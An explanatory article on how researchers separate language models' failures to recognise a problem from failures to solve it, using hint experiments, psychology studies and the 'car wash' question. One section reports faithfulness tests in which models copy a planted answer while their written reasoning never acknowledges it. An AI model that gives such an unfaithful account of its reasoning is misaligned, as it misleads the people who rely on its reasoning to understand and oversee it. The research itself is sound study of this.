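# Recognition and capability failures in AI models: not seeing the problem, or not being able to solve it

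## What is the difference between failing to recognise a problem and failing to solve it?

When a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gets a question wrong that takes several steps of reasoning, it may have misunderstood the question or made a mistake after that. In a recognition failure, the model does not identify the relevant fact, constraint or type of problem, but it succeeds once someone points this out. In a capability failure, the model still fails when given the right framing.

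The same wrong answer can come from failing to recognise a problem or from failing to solve it. In the Virginia Department of Education's *Practical Problems* (2025), a lesson plan on remainders, 18 people are going to a football game and each car holds 5. Suppose a model is asked how many cars they need and answers 3 instead of 4. It may have divided 18 by 5, got 3 with 3 left over, and dropped the remainder, which is the mistake the lesson plan warns teachers about. Or it may have recognised that the leftover passengers need a car, but miscounted the full cars as 2 before adding 1. Reminding the model that everyone needs a ride would fix the first error but not the second.

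A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions with known answers, usually records only whether the final answer matches, so two models could earn the same score for unrelated reasons. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested setting up a problem separately from calculating the answer. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The researchers asked models for her pay, then for the value of 12 × (50/60) with no story attached, then for the expression for her pay without its value, and finally for that expression with letters in place of the numbers. The models, which were small by current standards and answered without written working, set up the expression correctly far more often than they calculated it. Someone who saw only the low scores on the original question format might well have concluded that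 the models did not understand the problems.

Correct answers are also ambiguous, because a model may reach them without recognising the problem. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can choose the correct option in a practical dilemma just because it favours the cautious one.

Much of the evidence on these faults concerns reasoning models, language models trained to write out their working at length before they answer. These models normally choose each piece of text partly at random, so their answers to the same question can vary. Researchers therefore ask the same question many times and report the share of correct answers, a method called repeated sampling.

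### Where a solution can go wrong

Researchers in mathematics education described the early stages of solving a problem long before language models existed. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) summarises their account, in which a pupil first builds a picture of the situation from the text and then translates that picture into mathematics. Work on language models has divided the later stages more finely. A short puzzle from George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945) illustrates all of these stages: how can you bring exactly six quarts of water up from the river when you have only a four-quart pail and a nine-quart pail?

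A solver has to recognise a problem before solving it. It is not stated in the puzzle that the pails have no measuring marks, and a solver who overlooks this fills the large pail two-thirds full by eye and thinks the puzzle is solved.

Formulation means turning the described situation into a definite problem. Here that could be two numbers, one for the water in each pail, and a list of permitted moves: fill a pail, empty it, or pour from one into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. A solver might notice that the pails have no marks and still leave out the option of emptying one. Six quarts can't be reached without that move, so the solver would reason correctly from its own rules and wrongly report that the task is impossible. *From Abstract to Contextual* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case in which a problem allowed a gear at most six rotations per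 minute, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 did not work out that each rotation must then take at least ten seconds.

Strategy discovery is finding an approach that would solve a problem already correctly stated. In the pail problem, it helps to work backwards. Pouring three quarts out of the full nine-quart pail leaves six, and exactly three will fit in the four-quart pail if it already holds one. Pouring four quarts out of the full large pail twice leaves that one quart. A solver who doesn't think of working backwards pours water back and forth and may well give up.

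Execution is carrying out a known strategy correctly to the end. The solver fills the large pail, pours off four quarts twice, pours the remaining quart into the emptied small pail, refills the large one and tops up the small one from it. The solver can easily lose track of how much each pail holds. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) describes much the same fault in models that interpreted the rules of a simple imaginary machine correctly but lost track of its state over long runs.

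The last stage is combining partial results. A solver might be able to measure out one quart, and to get to six quarts if given one, yet fail the whole puzzle. This is a composition gap, in which a solver fails a whole problem although it can solve each intermediate step alone. Strohmaier and colleagues mention an experiment that chained school problems together so that each depended on the previous answer. The success rate of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 97 percent to 50 percent for chains of ten. Accumulated slips explain some of that fall, since ten independent steps at 97 percent would all come out right about 74 percent of the time. The rest looks more like trouble with combining the steps.

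In practice, solvers depart from this sequence to go back and reformulate the problem, and an early fault may only become visible much later. *How Far Are We?* (2026) compares language models with human experts in mathematical modelling contests. Many of the weaknesses that reviewers found in the late stages, such as unverified solutions, were consistent with vague assumptions and incomplete models at the start.

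### Which stages count as recognition

Noticing and formulation belong to recognition, and execution and combining belong to capability. By definition, though, a recognition failure must go away with help. A model that overlooks the missing marks, is told about them, and still cannot find the right sequence of pours has a capability failure, even though it failed first at noticing. Other schemes would label the same attempt differently. For example, *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), which studies how models handle conflicting instructions, assigns every failure to the first stage that breaks.

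Strategy discovery is the disputed case. Not finding a method is a recognition failure if the model knows a suitable one but does not think of it, and a capability failure if the model would have to invent one.

Much of strategy discovery is arguably recognition. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) cites older psychological research in which human experts choose a strategy by recognising the deep structure of a problem, often very quickly. Models sometimes fail at this step. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a post about models of early 2025, Kaj Sotala asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the shortest solution to a sliding-tile puzzle and got illegal moves and vanishing tiles. Sotala then asked first how to approach such puzzles in general, and Claude named an algorithm. When given the same tiles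 in the next message, it wrote and ran code that found the 15-move solution. Sotala's general question did not mention the algorithm, so Claude must already have known it.

*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) describes a case that looks more like a failure to invent a method than a failure to recognise the problem. Models that received feedback only on their final answers kept failing to discover a multi-step strategy for finding paths through a network. When the training examples spelled out the intermediate steps, language models readily learned to carry out the strategy. As far as one can tell, a reminder would not have been enough without those examples, because the models did not yet have the method.

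Many studies do not separate failing to recognise a problem from failing to solve it, and error classifications differ in how they categorise a badly chosen strategy. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as an error of logic and reasoning, but counts ignored conditions as errors of understanding. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) groups it with misused theorems and definitions as a conceptual error. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) puts misclassifying the problem and selecting the wrong procedure in a single class.

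The labels are therefore a poor guide when comparing results. It is safer to ask what help the model received and what it still had to do. Two further studies illustrate this. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) separates discovery from execution in olympiad proofs. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) separates "knowledge bottlenecks" from "execution bottlenecks" in small reasoning models.

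| Study | What the model receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | The original mathematical problem, without the story around it | Find a strategy and carry it out |
| Hasan and colleagues | A correct strategy sketch of at most 25 words | Expand the sketch into a full proof |
| Cheng and colleagues | The finished arithmetic expression | Calculate its value |
| Lee and colleagues | Relevant information without the answer, inserted into a failed attempt | Use the information and finish |

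Even the word "execution" has different meanings in these rows. Lee and colleagues restart a model partway through its working, usually eight times, and call the bottleneck execution if any continuation succeeds. A model that finds the right idea in only one of eight tries, but always finishes once it has the idea, would count as limited by execution there and by discovery in the olympiad study.

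Recognising a problem can mean having an internal trace of it, remarking on it in writing or changing the answer because of it. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), some models wrote that a measurement contradicted the rest of the problem but still reported the problem as solved. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) finds constraints that are detectable inside a model but have little effect on its decision. Whether these models recognised the problem depends on the criterion, and the definitions used here are based on the answer.

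Boman (2026) argues in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that the boundaries between stages are modelling choices, and that reducing errors by intervening at one stage does not show that this stage was their only cause. For example, a hint that formulates the problem very clearly might also bring the right strategy to mind.

### Three other reasons for a wrong answer

Missing knowledge is the capability failure most easily confused with a recognition failure, because supplying the fact fixes both. Suppose the pail puzzle asked for the answer in litres. A model that has never learned the size of a quart lacks the fact rather than overlooking it. Asking for the fact separately helps distinguish the two, because a model that can state it on request had it and did not use it. The "knowledge bottleneck" of Lee and colleagues does not separate these cases, since it covers both information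 a model never had and information it cannot reliably access or use.

A model can also fail because it runs out of output space. Developers and researchers cap the length of an answer, and a correct solution that is cut off halfway scores zero, just as a completely wrong one does. Strohmaier and colleagues found 120 incomplete answers among 7,175 and repeated those requests with a higher limit. Cao and colleagues put truncated answers in a residual category, separate from errors of formulation, calculation and logic. If raising the limit is enough to get the correct answer, the original failure is weak evidence about the model's recognition or capability.

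Models are also inconsistent between attempts. A model that answers a question correctly nine times out of ten can recognise and solve it, but it would get ten out of ten only about 35 percent of the time. Li and colleagues leave an all-correct criterion out of their main results because it mixes up reasoning with the stability of sampling. Comparing single attempts can also mislead, by making a useless hint appear to work. If a model is right half the time with or without a hint, it will be wrong on one attempt without the hint and then right on one attempt with it in a quarter of cases.

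### Why the answer matters

The two failures need different remedies. If a model has overlooked a fact, a clearer question or a standing instruction to check the preconditions may be enough. A model that cannot do the work needs more help, perhaps a tool, further training or a larger reasoning budget. Lee and colleagues compared two kinds of help for attempts that had gone wrong. When none of the model's continuations had succeeded, prompts such as "Wait, let me double-check" brought modest gains, and relevant information brought much larger ones. Further reflection mainly helped when the model could already reach a correct solution.

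Two models can get the same score for different reasons. Hasan and colleagues treat the chance of solving a problem within one block of computation as the chance of finding a workable strategy multiplied by the chance of completing it in that block. In a simplified version of their arithmetic, model A finds the strategy 20 percent of the time and always completes it, while model B always finds the strategy but completes it 20 percent of the time. Both score 20 percent. If both are given the strategy, A's score rises to 100 percent and B's stays at 20 percent.

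They also differ in how best to use a second block. If A's chance of finding the idea is the same in every block, its chance of success over two blocks is 36 percent whether it continues an unfinished attempt or starts over. B also has a 36 percent chance if it starts over, but it may do far better by continuing, since its unfinished attempt contains a sound plan and perhaps most of a proof.

The 20 percent score is therefore a fair estimate of how well B would do when working with someone who offers a good idea, but it seriously underestimates how well A would do. Anyone deciding what a model could be used or misused for would want to know which of the two they had tested, whether or not A's assisted success should count as its own ability.

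## How can a hint tell the two failures apart?

A hint experiment separates recognition failures from capability failures by comparing how often a solver succeeds on the same problems with and without a specified hint. Psychologists developed this design in studies of people, and their experiments showed much of what can go wrong with it.

### The radiation problem

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) provides the best-known example, using a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, and a weaker ray would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they reach a destructive dose only where they meet.

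Of 50 students who got no help, 8 percent thought of this solution. Another 47 first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads would blow up a large force but let small groups pass, so the general sends small groups down many roads at once. Gick and Holyoak told these students that the story might give them hints, and 76 percent found the solution.

The students who did better had both a story and a hint to use it, so a later experiment varied only the hint. Twenty-seven students memorised the general's story along with two irrelevant ones, and Gick and Holyoak told 12 of them that one of the stories might help. Eleven of those 12 (92 percent) found the solution, compared with 3 of the other 15 (20 percent). Both groups remembered the story about equally well.

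Even with the hint, students had to pick the right story out of three, match the soldiers to the rays and turn the general's plan into a medical procedure. Almost all of them managed this, so students who failed without the hint probably did so mainly because the story did not occur to them. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus interpret this line of results as a failure to access the story, not a failure to store it.

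Researchers can also give the hint to the same people after a first attempt. Seventeen students recalled only the general's story and then tried the radiation problem. Without a hint, 41 percent solved it. Another 35 percent solved it after Gick and Holyoak told them to use the story, and 24 percent never did. The extra attempt might help by itself, so ten other students read an irrelevant story between attempts, and none found the solution on a later attempt.

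*Schema induction and analogical transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983) examines what helps people notice such a connection. People who read two analogous stories found the solution more often than those who read one, both before and after a hint. Across the 1980 and 1983 experiments, typically about 10 percent of people found the solution with no story, 30 percent with a story, and 75 percent with a story and a hint to use it, according to *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987). Pedone (2001) puts the last figure nearer 80 percent.

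Psychologists call this comparison the hint/no-hint paradigm. Novick and Holyoak (1991) describe it as a common way to study how people retrieve relevant problems from memory.

### Do noticing and using come apart?

The comparison is more informative because some features make a story easier to notice without making it much easier to use. Holyoak and Koh found that resemblance to the problem can be one of them. They wrote several versions of a story about repairing the filament of a sealed light bulb with converging beams. Some versions used lasers, which resemble the rays in the radiation problem, and others used ultrasound. Before a hint, 51 percent of the laser readers and 26 percent of the ultrasound readers solved the radiation problem. After the hint, the totals were 68 and 64 percent.

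Holyoak and Koh also varied the reason for using weak beams. In some versions a strong beam would break the glass, much as a strong ray would harm healthy tissue, while in others no machine could produce a strong beam. Readers of the broken-glass versions did better both before the hint (54 against 23 percent) and in total (78 against 54 percent). Each version had only 15 or 16 readers, but the pattern fits the idea that noticing and using are partly separate steps.

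Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether people still notice a useful analogy when the setting changes. Their students read two analogous stories and wrote down how they were alike. Some tried the radiation problem immediately. In a separate experiment, others tried it after spending half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire or when they came back a week later.

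| When students tried the radiation problem | Solved before a hint | Solved in total, after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after comparing the stories | 47% | 68% |
| After 30 minutes on a questionnaire | 11% | 71% |
| A week later, in a different room | 7% | 47% |

After half an hour of other work, the students' success rate without a hint fell to roughly that of people who had read no story, while their success rate with a hint held up. From the rate without a hint alone, one might have concluded that the students had learned nothing from the stories.

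Catrambone and Holyoak later got more people to solve the radiation problem without a hint, even after a week's delay. They added a third story, asked more pointed questions about the stories and slightly reworded the problem to bring out what it shared with them. The wording of a question can therefore act as a hint, and "unaided" success is always measured with one particular wording.

In 1981, Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser measured recognition more directly by asking people to sort physics problems into groups without solving them. Novices tended to group problems that looked alike, such as those with inclined planes, while experts grouped problems that call for the same principle, such as the conservation of energy. Sorting measures recognition without a hint, although someone might sort a problem correctly and still not think of the principle when trying to solve it.

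The developmental psychologist John Flavell drew a similar distinction in research on children's memory. A child with a production deficiency does not think of using a strategy, such as repeating words to remember them, but remembers more when an adult suggests it. A child with a mediation deficiency uses the strategy but remembers no more. The adult's suggestion is in effect a hint that names the strategy, and it helps only the first child.

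### A simple model

A little arithmetic can turn the comparison into an estimate. Let r be the chance that a solver recognises a problem, and e the chance that it solves the problem once it has recognised it. Its unaided success rate, u, is then

u = r × e

If a hint supplies the recognition completely, only the solving is left, so the hinted success rate h equals e. Dividing one rate by the other gives

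r = u / h

Suppose a model solves 30 percent of problems unaided and 60 percent with a hint. Then e is 0.6, and r is 0.30 / 0.60, or 0.5. Perfect recognition would raise the model's success rate from 30 to 60 percent, a gain of 30 percentage points. Perfect solving, with recognition unchanged, would raise it to 50 percent, a gain of 20 points. Recognition is the larger obstacle here, but the model would need to improve at both to solve every problem.

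A hint can help considerably even when recognition is the smaller obstacle. If a hint raises success from 30 to 50 percent, the recognition rate r is 0.6 and the solving rate e is 0.5. Perfect recognition would then add 20 percentage points to the unhinted success rate, and perfect solving would add 30. In this model, recognition is the larger obstacle only when r is smaller than e, which happens when the unhinted success rate u is smaller than the square of the hinted rate h.

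Holyoak and Koh's typical rates of 30 and 75 percent give an r of 0.4 for the radiation problem. However, about 10 percent of people find the solution without a story, so they don't need to notice that the story is relevant. Subtracting them from both rates gives 20 and 65 percent, which lowers r to about 0.31. The simple model allows only one route to a correct answer, but a language model may have others, such as guessing. Guessing alone would give 25 percent on questions with four options.

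### What an average can hide

Researchers often report a single success rate for a whole set of problems, and applying the formula to such rates can give a badly wrong result. Suppose a model recognises half of the problems but cannot solve them, and could solve the other half but never recognises them. Unaided, it solves nothing, so u is 0. With hints, it solves the second half, so h is 0.5. The formula gives an r of 0, although the model recognises half of the problems.

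The formula can also overestimate recognition. If a model recognises and solves half of the problems, and can neither recognise nor solve the rest, u and h are both 0.5. The formula then gives a recognition rate of 1, although the true average is again 0.5.

This happens because the formula weights each problem by the model's chance of solving it with the hint, so problems that the model cannot solve even with help drop out. In the first example, zero is the correct rate of recognition among the problems that the model could solve. That rate may well be more useful to someone deciding whether better prompts are worth writing, but it is not the model's overall rate of recognition.

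Estimating r separately for each problem avoids averaging across problems, but it takes many attempts at each one. Hasan and colleagues do this for olympiad proofs, as part of a model that also tracks progress over time. Their hint is a short correct strategy, so their r is the chance of finding a workable strategy.

The division gives no valid estimate in two cases. When u and h are both zero, r cannot be estimated, because the model might have had the right idea every time or never. Hasan and colleagues enter zero for such problems and call this a convention. When u is larger than h, the formula gives an impossible chance above 1, so they set r to 1 and pool the hinted and unhinted attempts to estimate e.

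Chance alone can easily produce such reversals. Hasan and colleagues collected 24 unaided attempts per problem but only three with the hint. A model with a 60 percent chance of solving a problem with the hint would fail all three attempts about 6 percent of the time.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The estimate of r is only as accurate as the assumption that hinted success equals e. That assumption can fail in at least five ways, and researchers have controls for each.

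A hint must not give away any of the solution. If it does, the success rate with the hint is too high and recognition looks worse than it is. In the example with rates of 30 and 60 percent, a hint that gave away enough to raise h to 90 percent would lower the estimate of r from 0.5 to 0.33. For the football trip with 18 people and five to a car, "everyone needs a ride" is a fair hint, but "the last three people need a fourth car" contains the answer.

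One control is to check what the hint reveals by itself. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write hints for other models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. They checked 100 hints by hand and found none that revealed the answer. When they gave models the question, options and hint without the image, accuracy was 24 to 44 points lower than with the image, so most of the hints' benefit did not come from clues in the text.

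A hint can tell the two failures apart only if solving a problem after a hint also resembles solving it after one's own discovery. Gick and Holyoak's results suggest that it may not. They asked 45 students to work out what the general should do, and 22 thought of sending small groups down different roads. All 45 then tried the radiation problem and were advised to use the first problem if they could. Only 41 percent of those 22 solved it, compared with 76 percent of the students who had read the finished story.

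The students had typically written down about three ideas for the general, so the useful one was easy to overlook. Some had also left out that the groups must arrive together. If a supplied idea is easier to use than a solver's own rough version, u / h underestimates recognition. It would overestimate recognition if solvers tend to find approaches that suit them better than the one in the hint.

To check for this, researchers can supply a different correct idea or the same idea later. Hasan and colleagues did both. Replacing the strategy with an alternative made a modest difference on 38 problems. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88 of 114 attempts with the original and 82 with the alternative, while two other models did slightly better with the alternative. They also compared giving a strategy at the start with giving it after a long unsuccessful attempt. Timing hardly mattered for three of the four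 models, but Muse Spark 1.2 solved 34 of 71 attempts with the early hint and 17 with the late one.

A hint can tell the two failures apart only if the solver can use it. Otherwise, a failure after the hint looks like a capability failure even though the solver might have succeeded with a better hint. Some of Catrambone and Holyoak's students had read one relevant story and one irrelevant one. The hint raised the success rate from 25 to 30 percent among those who had only summarised the stories, and from 16 to 53 percent among those who had also compared them. Catrambone and Holyoak suspect that the extra work had made the relevant story easier to use.

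A language model may fail to use even a hint that contains the answer. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) added the correct answer to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and attributed it to a professor. GPT-4o solved 18 percent of the problems without a hint, 48 percent when the hint stated the answer, and only 26 percent when the hint expressed the answer as a calculation with two operations. GPT-4o can presumably do such arithmetic, so it probably failed many of these problems because it didn't act on the hint. When the answer appeared as "restricted data" instead of a professor's opinion, the success rate was 71 percent.

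Researchers can guard against this by trying several wordings of the same hint. They can also include one version that gives everything away. A model that fails even with that version is probably not using the hint, so its failure is poor evidence that the problem is too hard.

A hint must do more than push the model towards one answer. A hint that everyone needs a ride might lead the model to add a car to every answer, even when 20 people fill four cars exactly. Paired items, which include a second version of the question without the constraint, would reveal this.

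On an ordinary benchmark, researchers can count the correct answers that a hint spoils as well as the errors it repairs. They can also use a matched control, a hint of the same form with irrelevant or wrong content. Hou and colleagues did this by having their hint writer look at the wrong image, and Hasan and colleagues did it with strategies from other problems. These are Hou and colleagues' results for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, on questions about everyday images:

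| What the model received | Accuracy | Errors repaired | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and image | 78.3% | n/a | n/a |
| The same again, as a second attempt | 77.2% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| An instruction to rely on the visual evidence | 76.2% | 18.9% | 7.8% |
| A hint written for a different image | 74.9% | 20.9% | 10.2% |
| A hint written for this image | 84.3% | 49.4% | 6.0% |

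A hint about the wrong image corrected a fifth of the errors, but it also changed so many correct answers to wrong ones that overall accuracy fell. A researcher who tested hints only on questions the model had got wrong would have missed this, and might have counted all the corrected errors as recognition failures. The right hint corrected more than twice as many errors and spoiled fewer correct answers, which is much better evidence that its content mattered.

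Even a relevant hint can cause many new errors. On a benchmark of film stills, hints corrected 34 percent of the same model's errors but made 16 percent of its correct answers wrong. Because the model started with more correct answers than errors, its accuracy rose only from 61.6 to 65.0 percent.

People can also miss other ideas when they receive a hint. In Gick and Holyoak's experiment, 28 percent of the students without a story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays. Only 2 percent of those who had read about the general's attack did so. If a problem has several acceptable solutions, a hint towards one may prevent the solver from finding another that it would have found alone.

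Hinted and unhinted attempts must also use the same amount of computation, because a hint given after a failed attempt can appear to work when the model only needed another try. Hou and colleagues found that asking again without a hint fixed between 6 and 16 percent of errors, depending on the model. Hasan and colleagues compare hinted and unhinted attempts at the same number of tokens, the fragments of text in which models write.

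Revising a hint can also give the model extra attempts. If researchers revise a hint until the model gets the answer right, and each retry has a 16 percent chance of succeeding by luck, three useless hints would appear to fix 41 percent of errors. Hou and colleagues revised their training hints up to three times, but they measured the benefit on separate questions, with one new hint for each.

### Hint ladders

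A single hint separates what it supplies from everything that remains. A hint ladder, a series of hints that give away more and more, can show more precisely where a solver gets stuck. This is how one might look for Pólya's puzzle of getting six quarts from pails of four and nine:

| Hint | What the solver still has to do |
|---|---|
| Think about what these pails can measure. | Notice that they have no marks, and everything after that |
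| The pails have no measuring marks. | Set out the permitted moves and find a method |
| You can fill a pail, empty it, or pour from one into the other. | Find a method and carry it out |
| Work backwards from six quarts in the large pail. | Find the steps and carry them out |
| First get exactly one quart into the small pail. | Measure out one quart and then reach six |
| Fill the large pail and pour off four quarts twice, which leaves one. | Move that quart to the small pail and finish |

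If the success rate jumps when the solver is told that the pails have no marks, the solver had overlooked that fact. If the rate stays low until the hint to work backwards, the solver probably lacked a strategy. A solver that still fails after the last hint has trouble carrying out the solution, unless it is not using the hints.

The choice of hint can greatly change the estimate of recognition. Suppose a model solves such puzzles 10 percent of the time unaided, 20 percent of the time when told about the missing marks, and 80 percent of the time when told to work backwards. The hint about the marks gives an r of 0.5, and the hint about the strategy gives 0.125. The second value is lower because it counts finding the strategy as part of recognition. A reported r therefore means little without the exact hint. Hints near the end of the ladder also give away part of the solution, so they are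 useful for locating an obstacle but not for calculating r.

Each hint should go to a fresh copy of the model. If the hints come one after another in the same conversation, the later ones have an advantage because the model has had more attempts and can use what it has already worked out. Reporting the first hint that works for each problem also helps, since an average could hide the difference between problems that need only a reminder and problems that need nearly the whole solution.

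Even with a fresh copy, the steps are not fully separate, because a hint to work backwards may also prompt the model to think again about the pails. Giving the strategy first without the earlier hints and then with them would help show whether the model needed the strategy or only the reminder.

### Hints that plant an answer

Researchers also use the word "hint" in a different kind of test, which checks whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. They put a suggested answer in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions using it. The professor and "restricted data" hints come from a study of this kind by Marioriyad and colleagues, which extends an earlier design by Chen and colleagues.

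When Marioriyad and colleagues gave Gemini 2 Flash the correct answer and attributed it to a professor, the model's accuracy on the competition problems rose from 68 to 94 percent, and none of its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. On logic problems, hints presented as restricted data raised accuracy to as much as 87 percent, while models acknowledged them only 1 to 3 percent of the time. Incorrect suggestions lowered Gemini 2 Flash's accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems from 68 to 45 percent.

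The planted hint contains the answer, so the rise from 68 to 94 percent is not evidence that the model had overlooked something it could have solved. In a recognition experiment, by contrast, it hardly matters whether the model acknowledges using the hint, as long as the model still has to solve the problem itself.

The findings on faithfulness suggest that a model may copy an answer from a hint and write out working that appears independent, so a convincing solution does not show that the hint gave nothing away. Researchers can avoid relying on the model's account by testing what the hint reveals without the problem, as Hou and colleagues did when they withheld the image.

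## Why do models advise walking to the car wash?

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four said he should walk. He should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

This looks like a pure recognition failure, since the answer takes no further reasoning once a model recognizes that the car has to be at the car wash. Later experiments largely support this interpretation for models that get such questions wrong. They also show that a model can answer "drive" without recognizing this, which makes its score and the benefit of a hint harder to interpret.

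### The 53-model test

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to the models on behalf of Opper, which sells access to them. Each model had to choose between walking and driving and give its reasoning. On a single run, 11 chose driving. On ten further runs, only five chose it every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 chose driving on some of the ten runs, and 33 never chose it. The models that chose walking usually explained that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel.

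Of 10,000 people who answered the same question online, 71.5 percent chose driving. Some of the others may have clicked without much thought, but nearly all of them must have been able to work out that the car needed to be at the car wash. One wrong answer from a model is equally poor evidence that it can't solve the problem.

Some of the right answers rested on equally poor reasoning. In the single-run test, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In ten further runs, it gave much the same argument but recommended walking every time.

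Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right ten times out of ten, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times. Flash Lite may have understood that the car has to be at the car wash, or it may just favor driving. Telling these apart would require a second question in which the car can stay at home, such as whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to pick up a gift card.

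### Do newer models still fail?

The original question has become less useful as a test because models have had the chance to learn it. In a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, five of six models chose driving, including GPT-5.2, which had been wrong all ten times in the first test. In another Opper poll, one model supported its answer by citing coverage of which models pass.

Marina Danilevsky, a researcher quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, says the example no longer works because "it's been learned". Chris Hay, also of IBM, attributes the failures mostly to small models and to models with extended reasoning switched off. However, extended reasoning doesn't always prevent the failure. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks describes an April 2026 run in which DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer in its reasoning but then advised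 walking.

There seem to be no published results on this question for the newest models of late 2026. A correct answer from one of them would now be weak evidence that it can spot an unstated requirement.

Models from spring 2026 still failed many new questions of this kind. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, with added numbers that could lead a model to start calculating. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the problem and declined to go along with the request in 54.8 percent of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5 percent. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that a strong reasoning model had already failed. They also included no matching requests that would work, so the scores cannot show whether a model can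 tell the two kinds apart or is just sceptical of requests in general.

In many of the failures, the model had noticed the problem and helped anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44 percent of all its answers. Wu and colleagues retested four models on such cases, either revealing the problem or asking about the underlying fact without the task. More than 90 percent of the answers were then correct. They infer that the models have the knowledge but suppress it. However, they retested only cases in which the model had already noticed the problem. DeepSeek R1 never mentioned the problem in 60 percent of its answers, and the retest doesn't show what it knew in those cases.

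### What a different prompt can do

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested which prompts would get Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer the car wash question correctly. Jo set the distance at 100 metres and ran each version of the prompt 20 times.

| Added to the question | Runs that advised driving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
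| The role, and facts about the user, including that the car is in the driveway | 6 of 20 |
| The role, and an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result | 17 of 20 |
| The role, the facts and the instruction | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, plus background such as a recent road trip | 20 of 20 |

Telling the model to set out the situation, task, action and result (STAR) helped far more than telling it where the car was, even though the STAR instruction contains no information about cars. Jo attributes this to the model having to write down the goal before it recommends anything. In the 17 successful runs with the role and STAR alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash. In the three failures, it described the task in terms of the person.

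After a wrong answer, Jo asked the model how the car would get washed if its owner walked. With no other help in the prompt, the model corrected itself 95 percent of the time. That fits the definition of a recognition failure, but Jo acknowledges that the question is so leading it practically dictates the correction.

The experiment used one model and one question, and Jo never tested a version where walking is the right answer. The STAR instruction may have made the model notice the car, as its task descriptions suggest, or it may partly have made the model more inclined to recommend driving.

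In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 runs with the same STAR prompt. Jo did not test that model without STAR, so it might have been right anyway. But when Jo put STAR inside an interview coaching product's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long, the model was right in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

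Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its answer before reasoning. In one informal trial, the response began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, pointed out that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. This explanation is plausible, but Jo did not test it by removing or moving those instructions. The long prompt also told the model to answer as a candidate in a job interview, which might well cause the bad advice by itself.

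### How distance affects the answer

Li and colleagues measured the effect of distance more directly in the first version of *The Model Says Walk*, from March 2026. They took six fairly small models whose internal probabilities they could read, and compared how likely each was to answer "walk" or "drive" without any written working. Their score is

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means the model favours walking. On the car wash question, the six models scored between 2.2 and 13.8. Even the lowest score corresponds to odds of about nine to one in favour of walking.

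Li and colleagues then changed one part of the question at a time. Reversing the information about distance moved the score towards driving by 3.0 to 30.3. Reversing the goal, so that the car no longer needed washing, moved it by at most 3.5. Distance therefore mattered 9 to 38 times as much as the goal. The exact ratios are unreliable because some of the goal's effects were close to zero, but distance mattered much more in every model.

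They also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for trips to the car wash and to a coffee shop. Sensible advice for the coffee shop changes from walking to driving as the distance grows, but for the car wash it should always be to drive. All six models instead switched from walking to driving for the car wash at distances between 800 metres and 3 kilometres. A model that recommends driving to a car wash 5 kilometres away may therefore be going by the distance alone, without recognising that the car has to be there.

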